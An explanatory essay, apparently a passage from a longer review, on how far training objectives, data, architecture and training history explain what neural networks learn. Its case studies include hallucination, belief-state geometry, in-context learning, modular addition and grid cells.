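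There are also theoretical reasons to expect such effects to survive later training. In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) represent reasoning as a path through a tree, where easy steps are probable and hard steps are improbable. They prove that, in this model, reinforcement learning on checkable answers heavily favours a few paths that were already probable, and so loses rare paths that some problems need. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that the same later training can have different results depending on what a model learned before it. A prediction about o1 based only on the latest objective would therefore have been wrong.

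More recent tests support the frequency account less clearly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the names of the variables in logic problems. Models did best with single letters, which such problems probably use in the training data, and worst with random strings of 20 characters. But long strings also give a model more to copy, and the paper points out that small risks of error accumulate. At a 1% risk per step, a model completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time.

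Counting errors have changed too. In 2023 GPT-4 answered 30 when the correct count was 29, possibly because 30 is the more common number. A model that always answered with a multiple of ten would get the last digit right only about one time in ten. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined counts beyond the length at which models become unreliable, and found that the last digit was right in 49 of 56 replies, but the whole number was right in only 9. One model that answers without reasoning first, gemma-4-26b-a4b-it, most often gave a number exactly ten too low. Writing the counts as words rather than digits did not consistently change the length at which models began to fail. These errors suggest that the models may track the last digit separately from the rest, which is a hypothesis about their algorithm that does not follow from how often numbers appear in text.

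### Why models guess

Another behavioural prediction concerns hallucination, in which a model states something false with apparent confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination follows from two stages of training and evaluation that both favour guessing.

Their argument about the first stage starts from calibration. As in the example of tea and coffee, next-token prediction rewards a model for giving each continuation about the probability it has in the data. Suppose a body of text mentions 10,000 birthdays, 2,000 of which belong to people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next birthday in similar text will be a new one is about

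2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

A calibrated model has to assign about this much probability to birthdays that are not in its training data. Those birthdays can't be inferred from the rest of the data, so almost all of that probability goes to wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind on a model's errors, with some correction terms. They also prove, more generally, that a model's rate of false outputs is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid.

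The second stage is grading. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering at 60% confidence is worth

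0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

while answering at 80% confidence is worth 0.2.

Researchers already knew that language models hallucinate before this explanation appeared, so hallucination is not a new prediction. The link with facts that appear only once is more informative because it implies that models should make more errors on some kinds of fact than on others. McCoy and colleagues had already found something similar in the *Embers* experiments. When they asked five models for the birthdays of public figures, all five did much worse on less probable names, whereas input probability had little or no effect on most other tasks.

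In this account, the objective pushes the model towards calibration, the data determine how many facts are rare, and the grading explains why later training leaves the guessing in place. The argument about arbitrary facts hardly depends on the architecture, so the result is general. But it does not explain how a network stores the birthdays it does know, or why it picks one wrong date rather than another.

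### Predicting the arrangement of activations

A prediction about a network's activations would be stronger support for a selection level, because Marr's scheme places representations at the algorithmic level. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derived such a prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The residual stream is the set of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

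In one study, researchers trained transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols along the way. For example, such a model could have three states, 1, 2 and 3. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05, and then emits a letter. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same way.

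Someone who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state, but can keep a set of probabilities for the three states, called a belief state. Each new letter requires two calculations. The first allows for a possible move:

new probability of a state = 0.05 + 0.85 × old probability

The second multiplies each result by the probability that the state would emit the observed letter, then rescales the three numbers so they add up to 1.

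If the observer starts with a belief of one third in each state and sees an A, the belief becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Allowing for a move changes this to 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. If the next letter is B, the products are 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, which rescale to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Seeing B and then A would have given 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, so the belief depends on the order of the letters.

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every letter moves the point to one of three new places, and plotting the beliefs for all possible histories can produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues calculated such a fractal from the machine alone, then looked for weighted sums of the transformer's activations that matched the beliefs, much as Yamins and colleagues had fitted activations to neurons. The weighted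 sums reproduced the fractal closely, and the pattern became clearer as training went on.

The match is unlikely to be an artifact of fitting, because a map from, say, 64 activations to a position in a triangle has only 130 adjustable numbers, while there are 59,049 possible histories of just ten letters. A better-founded worry is that the result was too easy to get. In the machine above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in state 1. The right predictions determine the beliefs, so any network that predicts well must contain them in some form.

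For this reason, a second experiment is more informative. It used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before a group of three starts and after its first bit, but in the second case the bit after next will depend on the two before it. The transformer's activations distinguished these two situations, even though they differ only in what they imply about later bits. Here the information was spread over several layers. The final layer only has to produce the next prediction, which doesn't require all of it.

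The architecture helps explain this second result. Later positions in a transformer can read the activations at earlier ones, so information that doesn't help predict the next symbol can still lower the loss at later positions. An observer updates a belief one symbol at a time, but an attention head has to combine all the earlier symbols at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the patterns that this restriction should produce partway through the network, and finds them there.

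The data also don't fully determine the prediction, because different machines can generate the same sequences. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, chose sequences that a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate, but that have more compact mathematical descriptions. In both recurrent networks and transformers, the activations followed the compact descriptions. Predicting the activations correctly therefore depends on choosing the right description of the data.

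*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data that several independent machines produce together. A joint belief about five machines with three states each needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while separate beliefs need only ten. The transformers represented the machines separately. Early in training they did so even when the machines were not quite independent, which made their predictions worse. The data cannot explain that early separation, so it is evidence of inductive bias.

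Nobody knows the process that generates natural language, so these methods do not transfer to it directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, use a more general idea, the predictive sufficient statistic, which is a summary of everything in the past that helps to predict the future. For tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. An observer who initially considered every bias equally likely and then saw seven heads in ten tosses should give the next head a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67, whatever the order of the tosses. A text's mixture of topics is roughly comparable, in that it does not depend much on word order. Zhang and colleagues found that language models encode the topic mixtures that a standard statistical method infers, in both real and artificial text. This shows that the models represent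 something useful for prediction, but topics are only a small part of what predicts the next word.

Some features inside networks depend on the architecture instead of the objective. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also examined RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Its probabilities changed sharply just before the output, as GPT-2's did. Pythia's did not, even though Pythia has the same objective as GPT-2. This may be because GPT-2 and RoBERTa each use a single matrix to turn words into activations and activations back into words, while Pythia uses separate ones.

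### Data that produce in-context learning

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and found it surprising because models trained to predict the next token aren't explicitly trained to do it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the structure of language was responsible. Words come in bursts, so a name that appears once in a story will probably appear again soon. Many words are also rare, and a word's meaning can change with context.

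Chan and colleagues built these properties into an image-labelling task. A transformer was given eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label. Most characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could equally well memorise the labels in its weights. To find out which it had learned to do, the researchers tested it on characters that were not in its training data, with newly assigned labels, so memorised labels were useless.

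Networks did better on this test when their training data had more bursty sequences, more kinds of character, character labels that varied, or more variation among the images of each character. The same changes usually made the networks worse at recalling memorised labels. A single network could do both well when the frequencies of the characters were roughly proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common character appeared about half as often as the most common. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern.

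The objective stayed the same throughout these experiments, so it can't explain the differences, but the data do. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between accuracy and counts of web text. Learning in context required both a particular kind of data and a particular architecture, since recurrent networks trained on the same sequences did not acquire this ability as the transformers did. In some set-ups the ability fades with further training.

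### When models memorise and when they generalise

Ku and colleagues cite *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) as an example of what Bayesian models can explain at the computational level. Wurgaft and colleagues apply rational analysis to transformers trained on a fixed set of related tasks, and ask whether a network will memorise those tasks or learn a method that also works for new ones.

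One of their settings involves drawing balls from urns. Suppose training uses only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%. A memorising predictor assumes that every sequence comes from one of these urns, while a generalising predictor treats all proportions as possible. After 3 red balls in 4 draws, they give the next red ball probabilities of 0.76 and 0.67. The gap is wider when a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising predictor then assigns almost all probability to the 80% urn and gives 0.80, while the generalising predictor gives 0.60.

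Memorising does better on the training urns, but with many urns it takes a more complicated network. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it weighed these two considerations against each other. In simplified form,

log-odds of memorising = c × N^(1 − α) × (advantage in loss) − (extra complexity)

where N is the number of training steps and c and α are constants. When the log-odds are negative, the network should mostly generalise. As N grows, the first term can overtake the second, and the network should switch to memorising.

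The number of tasks determines when the switch happens. Suppose α is 0.5, and doubling the number of urns doubles the extra complexity and halves the advantage in loss. N^0.5 must then be four times as large for the switch to happen, which takes 16 times as many steps. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks, and found that it did. Their full model reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, without using the weights.

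This result is impressive for an explanation by objective and data, because the loss and the set of tasks account for much of the prediction. But the model also uses a penalty for complexity and a speed of learning, which describe inductive bias. It includes three constants that the researchers fitted to the networks' behaviour, so someone who knew only the objective and the tasks could not have predicted the step at which a given network would switch. The two candidate strategies also came from earlier studies of how such networks behave.

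### Whether these are just-so stories

Critics of Bayesian models of the mind have long complained about constants and assumptions that theorists choose after seeing the data. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compare these models with Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the camel got its hump. They argue that theorists can adjust the prior beliefs, the loss function and the description of the environment until almost any behaviour looks optimal. They also object that theorists seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model would fit as well.

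Anderson's analysis of memory could fit any point at which people stop searching, unless someone measures the cost and gain of searching independently. If the gain is ten times the cost, the analysis predicts that people stop when the probability of success falls to 0.1. If they stopped at 0.2 instead, a theorist could say that the gain was only five times the cost.

Thomas Griffiths (who later co-wrote the *Embers* papers), Nick Chater and others replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012). They distinguish the general Bayesian framework from the models people build with it. No experiment can refute the framework, and the same is true of other frameworks, such as using neural networks to model the mind. But each model makes definite assumptions that experiments can refute. This is a fair answer to the charge that Bayesian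 explanations are untestable, though it also means that one successful model does little to support the framework as a whole.

Language models suit this kind of explanation better than people do, because researchers can measure many of its assumptions. For instance, McCoy and colleagues counted how often different versions of Pig Latin appear in a large body of text similar to the training data of GPT models. The versions differ in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. The ending "-way" appeared 68 times, "-ay" 46 times, "-yay" 26 times, "-hay" 8 times and "-say" never. Models were generally more accurate at translating into the more common versions, and nobody could have adjusted the counts to fit the models' answers.

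Even so, these explanations can be adjusted somewhat to fit unexpected results. When models translated from Pig Latin back into English, the version of Pig Latin made a significant difference for only two of the five models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. That is plausible, but they offer it to explain a result that their original prediction did not lead them to expect, so it would need a separate test.

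The study of o1 has a similar weakness. Before giving their results, McCoy and colleagues say that training for reasoning might make o1 less sensitive to probability, or that o1 might stay sensitive because its training probably also included next-token prediction. They describe the mixed result as consistent with their approach, but a clear result in either direction would have been consistent with it too. To make the approach easier to refute, they would have to predict how large an effect a given amount of each kind of training has.

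The objection is weaker against the belief-state experiments. Shai and colleagues chose the process, so they knew it exactly, and they calculated the pattern before searching the activations for it. They also considered the simpler hypothesis that the network represents only the probabilities of the next symbol, and the results for the XOR process were evidence against it. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same sequences, which let them rule out an explanation by the data alone. But in both cases the researchers had designed the data. With a model trained on the web, researchers would first have to discover which of the many regularities in the data matter, and that makes it easier to choose an explanation after seeing the results.

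## What the objective leaves open, and whether the course of training settles it

Researchers who design the training data know exactly what training rewards, but this doesn't always tell them what procedure a network will learn. Nanda and colleagues' network does modular addition by composing rotations. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that similar networks trained on the same task with the same loss can learn to add in a different way.

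### Two ways to add

Zhong and colleagues call the first procedure the Clock. On a clock face, neighbouring hours are 30 degrees apart, so 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. To find the time three hours after 10, the procedure adds the angles to get 390 degrees. This is 30 degrees more than a full turn, so the answer is 1.

The second procedure, the Pizza, starts from the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the clock face. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, at 15 degrees. For 5 and 8, which also make 1, it is about 71% of the way out, at 195 degrees. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, but both lie on a single straight line through it, as do the midpoints of all the other pairs that make 1. Pairs that make 2 have their midpoints on another line, 15 degrees away. The network only needs to determine which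 line a midpoint is on, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's direction then gives the angle of the answer, since 15 degrees doubles to 30 and 195 doubles to 390, which is 30 plus a full turn.

For numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, the two procedures give these scores at a single frequency:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

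The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3. It falls to zero for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, which has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause mistakes. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right.

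They identified the procedures partly from these formulas. In a network with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs' embeddings. A Pizza network adds the embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, whereas a Clock network multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in an ordinary transformer.

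The architecture seems to decide between the procedures. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and fixed attention in different proportions:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × fixed attention

The networks mostly learned the Pizza at low α and the Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher α for wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention.

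Many networks did neither. Of the one-layer transformers that got every sum right, only 34% passed the researchers' strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and in networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing those networks for later work. Cao and Yamins would expect this variety, because they think an easy task leaves many solutions open.

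If Marr's computational level concerns only which answer scores highest, all these networks have the same description at that level. If the scores themselves count as the output, the Clock and the Pizza compute different functions, because only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs.

### How coarsely to describe the solution

The differences may matter less in a more abstract description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone find a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

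In the approximate version, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from ones that are off by 8 or 16. With frequency 35, the hardest wrong answers to rule out are off by 42. The two groups overlap very little, so combining them with a few more frequencies leaves only the right answer.

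McCracken and colleagues also prove a formula for how many frequencies a network needs. At a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give the right answer at least an even chance of beating every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. Squaring the modulus, to 12,769, raises the number only to eight. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

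The proof that neurons respond to groups of close candidates assumes that the neurons follow waves, and McCracken and colleagues note that it holds for any wave. So the main empirical finding behind this unification is that the networks use waves and combine a few frequencies, which is less specific than a claim about how a network combines them. McCracken and colleagues place the shared template at Marr's computational level, but the description at that level is addition modulo n. The template specifies steps, so it seems better to call it a coarse description at the algorithmic level.

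In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally and that networks with learned and fixed attention use the same representation. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's activations just before the first non-linear step after attention. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the activations formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, needed four dimensions. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave very similar results, though the difference was statistically significant.

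This is good evidence about that layer, but it doesn't fully explain why Zhong and colleagues found such different scores and responses to small changes, since two networks can have similar activations at one layer and process them differently afterwards. Researchers also seem not to have settled the question. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes Nanda and colleagues' network as using the Clock. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies, which is hard to reconcile with the low shares of networks that Zhong and colleagues counted as circular.

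How much the objective explains therefore depends on how finely researchers describe the solution. For addition modulo 59, the evidence suggests roughly this division:

| Feature of the network | What seems to decide it |
|---|---|
| It gets unseen sums right | The labels, enough training pairs, and weight decay or a substitute |
| It uses a handful of frequencies instead of all 29 | Learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer |
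| It combines them by the Clock or the Pizza, if these really differ | The strength of attention and the width of the layers |
| It uses one set of frequencies instead of another | The random starting weights |

McCracken and colleagues discovered the change in the second row but say they don't know why it happens. The objective is the same in all four rows, but it explains much only in the first.

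### Grid cells

Neuroscientists disagree about the opposite inference, from a mechanism to the objective that produced it. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, that respond to an animal's location. Each one fires at many places on the floor, arranged in a regular triangular lattice, so each place has six nearest neighbours in a hexagon. One proposal is that these cells exist for path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. For example, an animal that walks 2 metres east and 1 metre north in the dark can still know it is about 2.2 metres from where it started.

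Several groups trained networks to do this and found units that resembled grid cells. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) proposed a mathematical explanation of why training on such a task produces the lattices. If the explanation is right, it is a strong example of understanding part of the brain through the task it performs.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disagree in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most succeeded, with an average error below 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single unit with a high enough score was sufficient for a network to count, and the researchers concentrated their search on settings that had worked before.

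Whether grid cells appeared depended on the format in which the network had to output its position. None appeared when it output coordinates. In other set-ups it had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which are modelled on brain cells that fire in one or a few places. Grid cells didn't appear when each simulated cell had a simple bump of activity around its preferred place, but they did when a particular kind of trough surrounded the bump. Real place cells have no such trough.

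Pattern-formation theory, the kind of mathematics that Sorscher and colleagues used, suggests why the trough makes a difference. In a simplified version, the strength with which the target encourages a wave of spatial frequency k is

bump alone: e^(−k²/2)

bump with a trough twice as wide: e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)

Here the bump has a width of 1, and the bump and trough cancel out overall. The first expression is largest at k = 0, where there is no repeating pattern. The second is 0 at k = 0, rises to about 0.47 at k = 1 and falls to 0.14 at k = 2. Its peak is just below k = 1, which favours a wave that repeats about every 6.5 units. Doubling the widths of the bump and the trough doubles that distance. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher and colleagues add that keeping the units' activity from going below zero helps explain why the waves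 combine into hexagons.

The calculation also fits one of Schaeffer and colleagues' criticisms. The spacing of the networks' grids increased with the bump width that the researchers had chosen, so it was not a prediction about the brain. Real grid cells come in several groups, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next, whereas almost all the trained networks developed only one spacing.

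Even a suitable target did not guarantee grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 1,086 runs with a related type of target, in the range where the theory predicted lattices. Only one run scored better than the networks with the successful target, and two others that differed from it only in random seed did not. They conclude that such networks would probably never have led anyone to predict grid cells if biologists had not already discovered them.

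Sorscher, Yamins and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the results are less fragile than critics claim, and that critics should judge the simulations in the context of the published theory. They also report that their trained models fit recordings from neurons significantly better than hand-designed models do. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

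The two sides are closer on the mathematics than on its interpretation. A theory of which targets produce grids can be correct even if most targets don't, but it can't establish by itself that the brain has such a target. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these theories, gives a different account, in which encoding position efficiently is enough to produce hexagonal patterns. On this account, path integration isn't the source of the hexagons, but it explains why different cells' grids line up with each other.

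A defender of explanation by objective can point out that Schaeffer and colleagues did change the objective. "Track your position" describes a task, but the loss also depends on how the network must output that position, so networks with different targets had different training objectives. This is a fair point, but it makes the original inference to the brain harder, because someone who knows only that an animal needs to track its position doesn't know which loss to use. Schaeffer and colleagues add that several problems can have the same solution, and that a network trained on the brain's actual problem may still learn a different solution from the brain's.

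### When only the random seed differs

When only the random seed differs between networks, neither the objective nor the architecture can explain why they turn out differently. The modular-addition networks had different frequencies, and only one of the three grid networks succeeded. Such differences can also affect behaviour on new inputs. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, describes an example in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient. Her co-authors trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the models fell into distinct clusters, which helped to predict how each model would generalise.

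One explanation was that training had trapped the models in different regions of the space of possible weights. Another was that one cluster consisted of slower models that would eventually have joined the other. Both explanations fit the finished models, but they implied different behaviour during training, so Saphra and her colleagues looked at copies saved along the way. The models at the centre of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, which supports the first explanation, although some others did move to the better cluster.

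### Remnants of earlier training

Saphra's essay criticises researchers who interpret a finished network without considering how it developed. She compares them to Europeans who, before Darwin, thought that a nesting bird was honoured to feed a cuckoo's chick. Knowing how the cuckoo's habit evolved makes it easier to see that the bird is being tricked. Similarly, a striking pattern inside a network may look important only because it fits an appealing story.

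She suggests several other histories for such a pattern. It might be a remnant that once helped the network and no longer does, like the human tailbone. It might have been needed for something else to develop, as an eye needs cells that sense light before it can form images. It might have lost out to a competing feature, or never have been useful. She thinks remnants are likely because networks behave so differently early in training. For example, language models at first rely on the frequencies of short word sequences and only later show more complex linguistic patterns.

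The Pizza networks may contain a remnant. One network had three circles that could get 99.7% of the sums right by themselves. It also had three more circles that got only 16.7% right and contributed little to the final answers. Each of these had twice the frequency of one of the main circles, and doubling the frequency brings near-opposite numbers together. For example, on a circle of 59 numbers, 0 and 29 are about 177 degrees apart at frequency 1 but only 6 degrees apart at frequency 2. The extra circles are therefore well suited to the pairs that the main ones handle badly.

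Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to correct those mistakes, and that weight decay later reduced their influence. If so, a researcher who removed them from the finished network would correctly conclude that they now do little, but would miss why they formed. The conjecture could be tested by removing the extra circles from a copy of the network saved early in training. If it is right, this should do much more damage than removing them at the end. If it does no more damage, the circles may always have been by-products.

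If the conjecture is right, what lowered the loss changed as the rest of the network changed, even though the loss function and data stayed the same. A correction lowers the loss only while the main circles make mistakes. So anyone who explains the extra circles as selected by the objective has to say when training favoured them.

Saphra does not claim that every explanation needs a training history. Researchers can establish from the finished network that a neuron responds to a property, or that some information is available inside the network. She also accepts that watching training is not enough to show what causes what. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the narrowest technical definition of a "mechanistic" explanation requires a causal claim. Copies of the network saved during training can show that one structure appeared before another, but both might depend on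 an earlier change.

### Interfering with a stage

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) provides such causal evidence from language models that learn by filling in missing words. It examined attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, and measured how accurately their attention indicated which words were grammatically linked. This accuracy rose abruptly and then levelled off, but the loss kept falling steeply, and the models' ability to judge grammar improved in a second stage.

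Abrupt changes of this kind can be an artifact of the measurement. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task only 11% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% raises the rate for the whole task to 60%, even though the accuracy of each step rose gradually. The two stages remained when the researchers used measures without such all-or-nothing thresholds.

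The researchers tested whether the first stage was necessary for the second by adding a term to the loss that discouraged attention from following grammatical links. Models that never developed this structure did not acquire the usual grammatical abilities, which supports Saphra's idea that some structures depend on earlier ones. But suppressing the structure only briefly, early in training, produced a better final model. The researchers infer that the structure competes with other useful features.

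These results make it hard to explain the attention pattern by its usefulness alone. The pattern was useful for learning grammar, but forming it as early as possible was not best for the finished model, and gradient descent can't take such long-term effects into account. The experiment is limited because the additional term changed the objective while it was active, so the suppressed models differed in training recipe as well as history.

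### An ability that comes and goes

In-context learning can appear and then fade during training even though the objective stays fixed. Chan and colleagues had shown which properties of the data lead transformers to learn from examples in the prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for longer, on artificial data that a network could predict either from the examples in front of it or from associations stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to stored associations. This happened in models of various sizes and with several data sets, while the training loss kept falling.

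The falling loss rules out the simplest explanation, that something went wrong in training. The network was improving on its objective while it lost an ability that its users might have wanted. The experiment also matters in practice, because developers who want small models that are cheap to run often train them for a long time. Singh and colleagues ask how much of this extra training is wise.

The objective and the data can't by themselves explain why a simpler strategy comes first and a more accurate one replaces it later, since both were the same at the beginning and end of training. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues describe can explain this order, because it also takes account of inductive bias and the length of training.

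Whether memorisation or a more general strategy comes first varies by task. The modular-addition network memorised its training pairs before developing a general procedure, while Singh and colleagues' networks began with the more flexible strategy and ended by relying on memory. Researchers therefore have to find out which strategy is easier for a particular network to learn, which one the objective eventually favours, and how long the training lasts.

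### Detecting stages

Researchers can follow such changes easily when they already know the mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. For most networks, nobody knows in advance what to look for. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to find the stages of training first and then investigate what changed inside the network at each one.

One of its tools is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. A single weight is enough to illustrate it. If the loss is w², keeping it below 0.01 requires w to be between −0.1 and 0.1, and keeping it below 0.0001 requires a range ten times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, making the same reduction in the permitted loss narrows the range only about three times. The coefficient is the power that relates the two:

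size of the permitted range ∝ (permitted loss)^coefficient

The local learning coefficient is 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴. For a real network, researchers estimate it by making small random changes to the weights of a saved copy and measuring how the loss responds. If the coefficient is steady during training, changes, and then becomes steady again, the change may mark a transition between two stages. This can happen even when the loss changes very little.

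A change in the coefficient shows that the network has changed, but not how. To conclude that a network has moved from memorising to using a general procedure, researchers still have to examine its activations or its behaviour on new inputs. The stages therefore help researchers find where a mechanistic explanation is needed.

### Whether development is another level

The experiments give the selection level some support, but mostly for coarse features. The labels and weight decay help explain why a network learns to add at all, and the type of target helps explain why one develops grids. Explanations of finer features depend increasingly on the architecture, the starting weights and the order of events.

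A developmental explanation covers these factors better. It can explain why two networks trained with the same recipe end up in different clusters, or why an ability exists at one point in training and not at another. It is compatible with explanation by objective, since the loss determines the direction of every step. It also has to describe what the network is doing at each stage, such as which attention heads follow grammatical links. Marr's three questions apply to the network at step 5,000 and at step 20,000, and a developmental explanation connects the two sets of answers. This makes it more like one of Tinbergen's questions than a level above or below Marr's.

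The history of training also can't settle every question that the objective leaves open. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithm's description should include, and researchers can't determine that by examining saved copies of a network. In other cases the evidence is missing, because an outside researcher who has only a finished model can't see how it developed. Saphra recommends language models such as Pythia because their developers released copies from throughout training.
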